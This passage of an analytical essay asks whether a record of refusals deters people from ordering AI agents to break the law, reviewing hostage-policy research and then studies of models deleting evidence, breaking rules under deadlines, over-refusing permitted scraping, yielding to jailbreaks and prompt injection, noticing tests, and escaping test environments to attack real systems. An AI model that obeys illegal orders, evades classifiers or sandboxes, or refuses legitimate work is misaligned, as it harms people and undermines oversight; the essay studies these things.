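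Brandt and colleagues modelled kidnappings as random events around an average rate, estimated when that rate shifted, and then estimated how the kidnappers' past successes affected it. Between 2001 and 2013, such successes encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. Over the longer period from 1978, the figure was 26 to 57 per cent. They credit the American and British policy with preventing an 87 per cent rise in the median rate. Because this is an estimate of what would have happened without the policy, it could be right even if the number of Americans and Britons taken did not fall.

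Arin, Feess and Reich (2011) found a similar relationship in 1,448 hostage events across 125 countries between 1978 and 2005. By their estimate, a 10 per cent rise in the rate at which governments negotiate is associated with about 7 per cent more terrorist activity. This supports Brandt and colleagues only loosely, because governments can negotiate without conceding.

Jenkins, who has worked on hostage-taking since the early 1970s, found little sign of deterrence in the raw numbers. According to the Global Terrorism Database, kidnappers took 356 Americans between 1970 and 2016: 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s, 48 in the 2000s and 46 from 2010 to 2016. That is about eight a year, too few to reveal a modest effect of policy. Over the same period kidnappers took 149 Britons, 143 French citizens and 108 Germans, so the United States and Britain, which had the clearest policies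 of refusal, had the most victims of the four countries.

Two other studies support Jenkins's view. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* found no clear evidence that kidnappers target Americans less often because of the policy. In a 2015 report for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, which Jenkins summarises, Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton concluded that nationality has little influence on whom jihadist groups kidnap, though it seems to matter a great deal afterwards. Captors killed 47 per cent of American hostages and 12 per cent of other Western hostages. Hostility to the United States may explain part of that gap, but refusal may still do hostages great harm even if it protects other people.

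### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies make different comparisons. Jenkins compares countries by their number of victims, which also depends on how many of their citizens kidnappers can reach. If three times as many Americans as Germans worked in dangerous places, and refusal halved the risk to each American, there would still be one and a half times as many American victims as German ones. Brandt and colleagues ask whether kidnappings increase after kidnappers succeed, which is closer to a test of deterrence. But a strong kidnapping group may both take more hostages and extract more concessions, so the two could rise together even if neither caused the other. Jenkins suggests one such case, in which al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were the easiest targets.

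Secret payments also distort the evidence, because counting a paid release as a refusal makes refusal look less effective than it is. In 1971 the Tupamaros, an urban guerrilla group in Uruguay, released the British ambassador after holding him for eight months, although the government had freed no prisoners. Observers took this as a victory for refusal. In 2002 a British newspaper reported that Chile's president had brokered a deal to free him for £42,000. The kidnappers would have known about such a payment, but a researcher who counted the case as a refusal would treat any later kidnappings in Uruguay as evidence that refusal doesn't deter, when the group may have been responding to the money.

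Some terrorists make the opposite error and assume that a rescue or an escape was really a disguised deal. American conduct has encouraged this belief. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon, and as the kidnappers released some captives, they took others to replace them. The US government also lets families and companies pay ransoms, allows other governments to make concessions for American hostages, and exchanges prisoners in wartime. Jenkins thinks these distinctions make sense only to someone who knows American history. An agent could confuse officials just as much if it refused to delete emails because of a records law but deleted similar ones under a retention schedule.

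Some kidnappers profit even when no one pays. If a group would gain 10 from a ransom and 2 in publicity from a refusal, even certainty of refusal can't deter it. Jenkins notes that hostages can also shield a group from bombing, embarrass a government, or give the group an excuse to kill them and blame the other side. Criminal gangs want money, but they can get it from a family or an employer. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings of Americans, and Jenkins thinks most of these perpetrators were probably criminal gangs.

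Other kidnappers take whoever is within reach. If they choose victims before learning their nationality, a country's refusal to pay can't protect its own citizens in particular. It may still make kidnapping less profitable in general, and ransoms from one country may pay for attacks on the citizens of another. In that case, everyone benefits from the refusal, while the refusing country's hostages suffer the consequences. Comparisons between nationalities would not show this effect.

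The record in South America fits a combination of these explanations. Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one, so success evidently encouraged larger demands. Uruguay refused, and its kidnappings continued. Argentina also refused, and guerrillas there demanded ransoms from companies instead, and the demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Argentina had banned private ransom payments but rarely interfered with them. Similar bans in Italy and Colombia had little apparent effect, and an Italian family that worked with the authorities could still negotiate. Kidnappings fell in Brazil, Uruguay and Argentina only after their governments had crushed the guerrillas, often with torture and death squads.

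Jenkins argues that what happens to kidnappers matters more than any policy on concessions. American families have routinely paid ransoms for victims inside the United States, but kidnapping for ransom still became rare there because the police caught nearly all the kidnappers and juries readily convicted them. Brandt and colleagues found that deaths among terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, which they attribute to religious fundamentalists dominating their data. The two findings are compatible, since a criminal who wants to spend the ransom has more reason to fear a long sentence than does a militant who is prepared to die.

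The evidence that giving in attracts coercion is stronger than the evidence that refusing protects the refuser, and Jenkins cautiously leans the same way. Brandt and colleagues' estimates are the strongest quantitative evidence for a deterrent effect, but they cannot show that a reputation for refusal is enough to deter coercers who have other targets and other rewards.

### From human refusers to AI agents

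Human coercers take much larger risks than an official who rewords a prompt. A kidnapper has to seize someone, hide them for weeks or months, and avoid the police. Even in the loan game, a lender risked losing 110 francs to gain 30. With those payoffs and eight rounds left, the 17 per cent homemade prior is just above the threshold of 15 per cent. If the official's gain from a deletion is 99 times her loss from a refusal, the corresponding threshold is 92 per cent, and a 17 per cent prior would make no difference. She would face the same odds as the lenders only if she stood to lose more from a refusal than a quarter of what she hoped to gain.

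The most useful lesson from kidnapping may therefore be that punishment can deter coercion even when victims give in. Ransoms were easy to get inside the United States, but the prospect of arrest still kept most criminals away. The prospect of prosecution could likewise protect an agent that sometimes fails to refuse illegal orders, if those orders are likely to reach a prosecutor whom the coercer doesn't control.

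Displacement is also likely to be easier with AI. Argentina's guerrillas had to find new victims and new methods when the government refused them, while an official may only have to select a different model from a menu. The public-good problem also applies to AI. If coercers try whichever agent their office uses, one developer's refusals may discourage illegal orders in general without reducing the pressure on its own agents.

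An AI agent's refusals may be less public than those in the laboratory or in hostage cases. Lenders in the laboratory knew the outcome of every earlier loan, and a government that refuses to make concessions for a hostage usually does so publicly. When an agent declines to delete emails, only the official may know, and the refusal may be recorded only in a log file. Even if the developer publishes its record, that record may omit concessions that coercers know about. In the British ambassador's case, the coercers who had been paid would have known more than the public did for 30 years.

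Human refusers also last longer. A borrower in the experiments was the same person in all eight rounds. The American policy has outlasted every official who was in office in 1973, although at least one administration secretly broke it. A government resembles an AI developer in this respect, so evidence from hostage-taking is more relevant to a developer's reputation than to a single model version's.

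The time officials need to learn how a model version behaves may be the tighter limit on its reputation. Camerer and Weigelt's subjects approached the predicted behaviour only after playing the game many times with immediate feedback. An official might give an illegal order once in several years, and by the next one the agent may be running on a model that she has never tested.

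## Controlled tests of AI agents: do they hold firm, and do they respond to reputation?

A record of refusals deters coercion only if agents refuse under pressure and would-be coercers take the record into account. Researchers have tested directly whether AI agents refuse, by ordering them to cheat, ignore regulations, infringe copyright and destroy evidence. There is far less evidence on how coercers use a record, and most of it comes from games between AI players.

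### People and machines told to cheat

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave the same dishonest orders to people and to language models. They asked 390 participants to write instructions for an agent that would report ten die rolls on their behalf. Participants earned one cent for a reported 1 and six cents for a reported 6. Some asked for honest reports and others for a 6 every time. The agents were other participants and four language models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. A second experiment replaced the dice with earnings that the agent had to declare for a 35 per cent tax, which went to the Red Cross.

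Human agents carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 60 per cent of these requests in the tax game and about 95 per cent in the dice game, where Llama complied 79 per cent of the time and the other three models 98 per cent.

The experimenters also tried adding warnings. Only an explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the principal's own message, got all four models to report the dice rolls mostly honestly. A dishonest principal would be unlikely to add such a ban, so an operator would have to append it automatically and write a separate one for each kind of misconduct.

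Misreporting a die roll isn't a crime, and developers have since replaced all four models. Some newer models refuse serious crimes every time in tests, but those tests use different tasks, so they don't show how much the difference between machines and people has shrunk.

### An order to destroy evidence

The test closest to the official's order is *I must delete the evidence*, in which a chief executive tells an agent to delete a whistleblower's messages. The experiment ran ten times on each of 16 models in January 2026, and the agents deleted the evidence in 105 of the 160 runs.

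| Refusals in ten runs | Models |
|---|---|
| 10 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3, GPT-5.2 |
| 5 | Kimi K2 Thinking, Grok 4 |
| 3 | Llama 3.3 70B |
| 1 | DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
| 0 | Nova 2 Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super, Mistral Large, GPT-4.1, Grok 3, GLM 4.7 |

A model's developer was a poor predictor of these results. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 deleted the messages every time, while its o3 and GPT-5.2 never did. Models also did not behave consistently across different kinds of wrongdoing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the chief executive in all ten runs, but in the dice game it had carried out nearly every request to cheat. A record of refusing to cover up violence should therefore do little to deter a coercer who wants a small fraud.

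The models' responses also depended on wording. In exploratory runs, GPT-4.1 refused if the chief executive mentioned murder explicitly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes deleted the messages if the signs of harm were fainter, for instance without the word "bleeding". An official who knew this would tell the agent as little as possible about why she wanted the emails deleted.

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. Ten refusals in ten runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The four models may also have recognised that they were being tested. In repeat runs where they were asked whether the situation was real, Claude Sonnet 4 always answered that it was an evaluation, and GPT-5.2 did so seven times in ten. But the question may have made them suspect a test, so these answers don't show whether they already did in the original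 runs.

The low scores may somewhat understate the models' willingness to refuse. The agent's standing instructions put profit first and told it to delete messages that could expose the firm to liability, so the order was close to what it had already been told to do. But the chief executive asked only once and made no threats.

### Deadlines, permission and small fines

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) varied the pressure systematically. They set up twelve models as purchasing assistants in a simulated company and included a state environmental regulation in their instructions. An employee then asked for printer toner. The cheapest supplier with the relevant environmental certificate charged $5,200, while the cheapest without it charged $2,800 and delivered five days sooner. The table shows how often each model chose a certified supplier in three of the many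 conditions.

| Model | Rule stated as a command | Same command, with a small fine and an unlikely audit | Urgent request, despite a standing order to obey the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 39% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 96% | 16% |
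| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 12% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96% | 84% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Each figure comes from at most 25 runs, so differences of about ten points mean little, but many are much larger.

Almost every model obeyed a plain command. Telling the agent about a $2,400 fine and an unlikely audit made several of them less obedient, because they could now calculate that breaking the rule was cheaper. When the fine was large and an audit likely, Gemini 3 Flash went back to complying every time. The "henchman" of the law-following proposal would behave this way once it knew the penalty and the chance of being caught. An official could exploit this behavior by telling the archive agent, perhaps truthfully, that nobody has ever been prosecuted under the records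 law.

Deadlines were the most effective tactic for getting agents to break the law. When the rule was stated more softly, the fine was small and agents had no standing order to follow the law regardless of what the user asked, an urgent request reduced every model's compliance to 9 per cent or less. Adding the standing order restored full compliance under urgency only in Qwen, though it helped more against other tactics. Averaged over nine kinds of pressure, including urgency, it raised Grok's compliance by 76 percentage points but GLM's by only 7.

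Pressure from a manager or the board also lowered compliance. When a manager gave blanket permission to choose any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and enforcement level. A board policy of cutting costs cut compliance to between 0 and 4 per cent in five models, however large the fine. Blunt assertions of authority from the employee were less effective, presumably because they look more like the requests that models learn to refuse.

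Okamoto and colleagues give overall compliance rates of 43.5 to 89.5 per cent across the twelve models, but counting all the non-compliance as lawbreaking would overstate it. One version of the rule said that certification wasn't mandatory, so choosing an uncertified supplier under that version was arguably lawful. The tests in which compliance collapsed under deadlines also used the softer wording, which mentioned the regulation but contained no command.

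Two of their results are more encouraging for deterrence. News that a regulator had fined another company raised Grok's compliance from 8 to 92 per cent in the low-enforcement condition. In 96 per cent of 6,743 violations, the agent mentioned the regulation in its explanation. If the archive agent behaved similarly, an auditor who read its log would find most of its failures and the official's order.

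Time pressure had a similar effect in *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026), which tested eleven models on designing web pages, merchandise and slide decks. The agents could choose between public-domain photographs and very similar copyrighted ones. The open-weight models infringed more under time pressure, and also when a user assured them that licences didn't matter. With that assurance, they diverged sharply from the proprietary models, which would matter to a coercer who can choose which model to use. Some of the infringements may have been careless, though, since an agent had to open a separate data file to learn who owned a photograph. Even when instructed to respect copyright, the agents chose copyrighted photographs substantially more often than people did.

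None of these pressures is a threat against the agent, but Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied coercion between AI agents in *Inter-Agent Influence*. When one agent attempted coercion, the other became about 15 percentage points more likely to approve a request it should have rejected. Across all cases in which the first agent was instructed to use coercion, the increase was about 6 points.

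### Refusing the wording instead of the act

A high refusal rate can also mislead. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) asked six agents to scrape websites, or copy their content automatically. Of the 1,895 sites, 1,626 expressly forbade scraping in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors. Ignoring such a ban may breach a contract or violate computer-crime law.

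When given only the task, five of the six agents scraped nearly all the forbidden sites, and the sixth, Grok 4.20, declined to scrape 11 per cent. When the experimenters told the agents to ignore the sites' terms, Claude Opus 4.6 declined 99.7 per cent of the forbidden sites, Gemini 3.1 Pro 41.6 per cent, GPT-5.2 11.7 per cent, Kimi K2.5 9.5 per cent, Qwen3 Max 1.7 per cent and Grok 0.6 per cent.

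Claude's record under that instruction would look almost perfect in a log. But Claude also declined to scrape 98.5 per cent of the sites that had no such ban, so its refusals had almost no connection to whether scraping was allowed. Imperial and colleagues suggest that the phrase about ignoring the terms may have triggered a blanket refusal. A coercer who left the phrase out would have found the same agent willing to scrape nearly any site.

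Claude was much better at telling forbidden sites from the others when the prompt included the full text of each site's rules, declining 83.6 per cent of the forbidden sites and 8.2 per cent of the others. The archive agent may similarly need the text of the records law in its prompt, and an official who controls its instructions could remove that text without giving an order that sounds illegal.

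The 180 people who did the same kind of task respected the bans about as often as the agents did, but refused permitted scraping far more often.

### AI players who learn about each other's past

A coercer may be an AI agent, such as a minister's assistant that sends instructions to the archive agent. Whether such a coercer would respond to a track record depends on how language models use information about another player's past behavior. The available experiments measure cooperation, so they are only indirect evidence about deterrence, as are the lending games with human players.

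In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four games in which each player gains by exploiting the others but all do better if they cooperate. In their prisoner's dilemma, for example, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. All the models defected when they played the games once with no arrangement to support cooperation.

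The experimenters then added arrangements that could make cooperation worthwhile. In one, players met new partners each round and saw those partners' past interactions. The cooperation that repeated play had produced fell drastically when partners varied, although in theory this information is enough to sustain it. The arrangements that worked best were binding contracts with payments attached and neutral mediators to whom players could delegate their decisions.

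The models mostly gave self-interest as the reason for their choices, so an AI coercer might well calculate whether attempting coercion was worthwhile. But if the results carry over, a penalty written into a contract would restrain it more reliably than another agent's track record.

The history in this experiment also included what a player's earlier partners had done before. Defecting against a known cheat means something different from defecting against a cooperator, and the same is true of refusing a lawful deletion rather than an illegal one.

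de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, tested a simpler kind of reputation. Before 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each model learned that its partner was cooperative, competitive or unknown, supposedly on the basis of a questionnaire. The partner was a script that played either generously or exploitatively and showed facial expressions after each round. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each played 702 of these matches.

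In an analysis that pooled the models with an earlier human sample, players cooperated 58.5 per cent of the time with partners who had a good reputation and 33.4 per cent with those with a bad one. The table compares the effect of the reputation label with that of the partner's actual play. The values are partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor accounts for once the effects of the other factors are set aside.

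| Player | Partner's stated reputation | Partner's actual play |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Humans | 0.02 | 0.18 |

All the models relied on the label more than people did, but they relied on experience even more. An AI coercer that behaved like Claude 3.5 might read an agent's record, try to coerce the agent anyway, and then rely on the result. Where attempts take little effort, it would gain that experience within minutes.

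de Melo and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models that reason at length before answering: Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. These relied mainly on the partner's play and reputation, and used facial expressions more selectively. Some kept cooperating in the final round while others systematically defected, much as a pliable player gives way to its last coercer. However, a label from a questionnaire isn't a track record, and none of these models had to judge whether a history of refusals was genuine or relevant.

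### People choosing between agents by their records

A supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues comes closest to a test with human coercers. Participants saw a series of each agent's past reports, then chose an agent to report die rolls for them. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

So people do act on an agent's record, but here they used it to find one that would cheat. This displacement suggests that publishing refusal records could help coercers by showing them which agents to avoid and which to hire. But the result concerns a choice between agents, and it doesn't show what people would do if every available agent had a record of refusing, or if asking an agent to cheat carried a risk.

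### The missing experiment

A direct test of deterrence would show would-be coercers an agent's history of refusals and measure whether they gave up. It could reasonably use the tax game, where participants would earn money and could ask an agent to under-declare it. Beforehand, a random half would see that the agent's last 20 jobs were all requests to under-declare, and that it refused every one. The rest would see 20 honest declarations, which give little indication of how the agent responds to a dishonest request. Within each half, a random group could also switch to another agent with no history. The experimenters would record whether each participant asked the first agent to cheat, took the request to the other agent, or gave up and declared honestly. To avoid deceiving anyone, they would need to generate the histories by running the agents on real requests.

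For participants who could switch agents, the important comparison is of total requests to cheat across both agents. If the record reduces requests to the first agent but leaves the total unchanged, it has only shifted requests to the other agent.

This comparison determines the sample size. In the dice experiment, about a quarter of written instructions asked for some cheating. Suppose a strong record cut this to 15 per cent when participants had no other agent. Detecting this fall with 80 per cent probability, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, would take about 250 people per group. If participants could switch to another agent and half of those deterred did so, total requests would fall only to 20 per cent, and detecting that smaller fall would take about 1,100 people per group. The whole experiment would then need about 2,700 participants, roughly seven times the number who wrote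 instructions in the dice experiment.

The participant must also lose something when a request is refused, or no record could deter her. The earlier forecasting rule for a fixed policy gives about a 95 per cent chance of another refusal after 20 refusals in 20 attempts. Given that record, she should stay away if a refusal would lose her a ninth of what she hoped to gain, but try if it would lose her only a ninety-ninth. The main experiment could use the larger loss, with extra groups to check whether deterrence disappears at the smaller one.

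Other groups could see the same 20 refusals with a note that they came from the previous version of the model, or from a different model by the same developer. Comparing these groups with the main one would show how much of a reputation people carry over to a new version, which was only assumed in the calculations about version turnover. A group that saw 19 refusals and one successful jailbreak would show how much a single failure damages the reputation.

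The experimenters should let participants try again after a refusal, since a record of refusals might discourage a first request but not repeated attempts. They should also ask participants how likely they think a refusal is. A longer or better-verified record might deter people who try because they doubt the record, but not people who try even though they expect to be refused.

Paid volunteers who cheat for cents differ from officials trying to hide a crime, who have far more to gain and lose. Researchers could narrow that gap by recruiting people who manage records or purchasing for a living. They could also run the same design at little cost with AI agents in the coercer's role, but the results would apply only to those models.

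## What the public record of deployed AI systems shows

Participants in such an experiment would see an agent's last 20 jobs. There appears to be no public register of the illegal orders that AI agents receive, so the official with the emails would have to piece a record together from documents that developers, government testers and journalists publish for other reasons.

Developers issue a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models from several companies. The International AI Safety Report reviews the research as a whole. Red-teamers, often under contract to the developer, attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents in their own tests had acted against real systems.

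| Document | Who measures | What they count | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | Mostly the developer's staff | Replies to test prompts; attempts to break the safeguards | What real principals order, and whether the model obeys |
| AISI reports | Government testers | Expert time needed for a jailbreak; actions in simulated networks | Everyday use |
| International AI Safety Report | Researchers reviewing other people's work | Published findings | Whatever companies keep to themselves |
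| Red-teaming results | Contractors and independent researchers | Hours or attempts before a safeguard fails | Most ordinary crimes, such as destroying records |
| Incident disclosures | The organisation whose agents misbehaved | Unauthorised actions that it found in its own logs | Incidents that nobody looked for |

The official would most like to know how often an agent refuses when its own principal orders a crime. The closest figures still come from the January 2026 deletion experiment, which was a simulation.

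### Refusals and wrongful refusals from one version to the next

The fullest comparison Anthropic has published of several models on one test is in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July. Testers sent each model single requests in seven languages, across 16 areas of the company's usage policy. For harmful requests, they measured the share of replies that did not help with the harm, including replies that steered the user towards something safe. For legitimate requests on the same subjects, they counted refusals. They tested each model on its own, as a business would reach it through Anthropic's programming interface (API), and on Claude.ai, the consumer service, where Anthropic adds standing instructions.

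| Model | Harmless replies to harmful requests, API | Same, Claude.ai | Refusals of acceptable requests, API | Same, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.55% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |

On the API, Opus 5 failed on about 37 harmful requests in a thousand, against 25 for Opus 4.8. It wrongly refused about one acceptable request in a thousand, down from 3.5 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports another slight drop in the harmless rate and still few refusals of acceptable requests. Over three successive Opus models, the record moved a little in the coercer's favour, but the change is too small to matter to most coercers. If the official took the rates at face value, the step from Opus 4.8 to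 Opus 5 would change her decision only if her threshold lay between 96.3 and 97.5 per cent.

Anthropic's instructions on Claude.ai made more difference than the change of version. They cut Opus 5's failures from 37 in a thousand to 15, and raised its wrongful refusals from about one in a thousand to five. The archive agent would run on the agency's instructions, not Anthropic's, so the API figures are the better guide to its behavior.

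Comparisons over a longer period are unreliable because the tests change. In Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, Opus 4.1 scored 98.76 per cent on harmful requests, up from 97.27 per cent for Opus 4. Anthropic has since changed the questions, so an official who compared that score with Opus 5's could be misled into concluding that Claude had become three times as likely to help with something harmful. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic added a category on illegal and controlled substances, and Claude Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of those requests. Without that category, it would have scored almost the same as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The older models' scores in the July table also differ from those Anthropic first published, because it reran the models on updated tests.

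The substances category also suggests that a weakness in one version can persist in the next. In July, Anthropic attributed Opus 5's lower score mainly to illegal substances and disordered eating, and said it had seen the same pattern in past releases. In September, illegal substances again accounted for most of Opus 5.5's decline. A coercer who learned of this weakness in one version could reasonably have tried to exploit it in the next.

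Refusal rates change less predictably when the models work as agents. Anthropic found that on security-related tasks in Claude Code, its coding agent, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more of the acceptable ones. With the production safeguards switched off, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security work more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious requests least often. Treating "Claude" as a single player with one refusal rate would hide both changes.

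Anthropic itself has warned against relying on such scores, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The company says that tests of single messages miss people who escalate gradually, and that refusal rates alone can reward a model for turning away users who need help. The first problem matters here because the official is also unlikely to stop after one message. Opus 5's results on child safety illustrate this problem. The model gave a harmless reply to every harmful request in single-message tests, but behaved appropriately throughout only 86 per cent of longer simulated conversations on the API.

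### What a count of blocked requests leaves open

Some refusals come from classifiers, separate programs that screen a model's traffic and block what looks dangerous. This matters for reputation because a developer can sell the same weights with different classifiers under different names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as one underlying model. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and approved organisations can apply for Mythos. Fable's refusals in those fields therefore partly reflect its classifiers and are a poor guide to how Mythos would respond.

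According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust. If that is right, and users made similar requests to both models, over half of Fable 5.1's blocks were unnecessary. Anthropic had acknowledged that Fable 5.1 would block some harmless requests out of caution. Someone who saw only the falling count could mistake this improvement for a developer giving in to pressure.

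A blocked request is also not always refused. When Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, Anthropic has Opus 4.8 answer it, and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. An observer would need to see the second model's answer to judge whether the user got help with something illegal.

### How much work a jailbreak takes

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures a model's resistance to misuse by the effort AISI's experts need to overcome it. For some kinds of malicious request, that effort differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, had risen from minutes to several hours. AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested. Several hours of expert work might well deter an official acting alone, but a ministry could easily afford it.

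The improvement is also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, attributes it to companies' investment in protecting against a subset of misuse. The speaker's team may still need only about ten minutes to jailbreak a model for other requests, so a model can look robust in its system card and fail publicly soon after release. The time needed to jailbreak the latest models also varied by provider, from about 30 minutes to about five hours, and a coercer who can choose her provider would care about the shortest time.

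For Opus 5, Anthropic hired outside testers to attack its cybersecurity safeguards:

- Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours and completed one of the set tasks, with prompting specific to that task. It found no new universal jailbreak.
- 10a Labs spent around 16 hours and completed none.
- Gray Swan ran an automated attacker with 150 attempts per task, and it completed none.

These results are much better evidence than a count of routine refusals. If the automated attacker's attempts were independent, 150 unsuccessful attempts on a task put its success rate below about 2 per cent, by the rule used earlier for runs without a failure. But the results cover cyberattacks, where Anthropic has concentrated its defences. They are not evidence that a classifier would check an order to delete emails. The model's training might be the only obstacle to such an order, and Anthropic reports that Opus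 5's failures in several areas clustered in requests with a seemingly innocent framing.

Anthropic also says it has found no "critical severity" jailbreak for Opus 5. It grades severity by how much a method adds to the attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily people can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. The scale makes sense for a company worried about mass misuse, but an official needs a method to work only once, so Trajectory Labs' narrow success would be enough if it were on the right task.

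A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in something the agent reads, had become less successful over time. According to the security company Aikido, the report's 2026 edition still found that attackers could get through to many major models with relatively few attempts. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* puts the success rate at about 50 per cent when attackers have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 7 per cent chance of success, and 30 attempts would have a nearly 88 per cent chance of at least one success. These rates don't apply to the official, who can instruct her agent directly, but they support the assumption in the calculations above that repeated attempts raise the chance of success.

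Another worry is who evaluates the models. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 to debug the systems it was using to evaluate Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed this, and it may not have biased the results, but officials and customers have no independent way to check.

Few published figures show how quickly developers fix weaknesses. Anthropic lists a bug bounty and "rapid-response options for jailbreaks" among its protections against chemical and biological misuse. Without these, a published jailbreak method would stay useful for longer. A developer can presumably adjust a classifier or a standing instruction in days. Weaknesses in the model itself seem to last longer, since the weakness on illegal substances was still present in Opus 5.5, released two months after Opus 5.

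### Agents that broke into real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

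AISI had a similar problem. In its account of the incident, AISI explains that it was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. CyberScoop reports that on 28 July staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems and traced unsanctioned actions on the internet to 10 of the runs. The independent researcher Simon Willison found this unsurprising because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

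Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) adds milder cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world effects as minimal.

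The incidents are not failures of lawful refusal, because nobody had ordered these agents to break into the systems they entered. But a law-following agent must also avoid illegal means when its task is lawful, so the incidents are evidence against any claim that these models reliably keep to the law. They also give the official some reason to hope the agent will obey her. To refuse, it must put a records law ahead of its assigned job, and in these runs agents put the job first.

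How far she should generalise is less clear. The testers had asked for hacking, and an agent in a hacking exercise may mistake a real server for part of the exercise. An archive agent given a plain order to destroy evidence would not face that ambiguity. Opus 5's results also suggest that a model can resist misuse and still try to evade restrictions on its own behaviour. It cooperated with misuse less than any other model in Anthropic's audit, yet the company's monitoring caught it trying to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs.

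AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, also measured unauthorised action in a simulation that included maintainers of open-source software. The tests looked at supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, a pre-release Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). No one had requested the attacks, so the figures don't measure how often either model would refuse an order to carry one out.

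Astra, the newer model, did better than Sol in a different simulation. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra looks about twice as good as Sol on this test, but more than four times worse on the other. To a coercer, whether Astra has kept, lost or improved on Sol's record depends on which test she thinks resembles her own situation.

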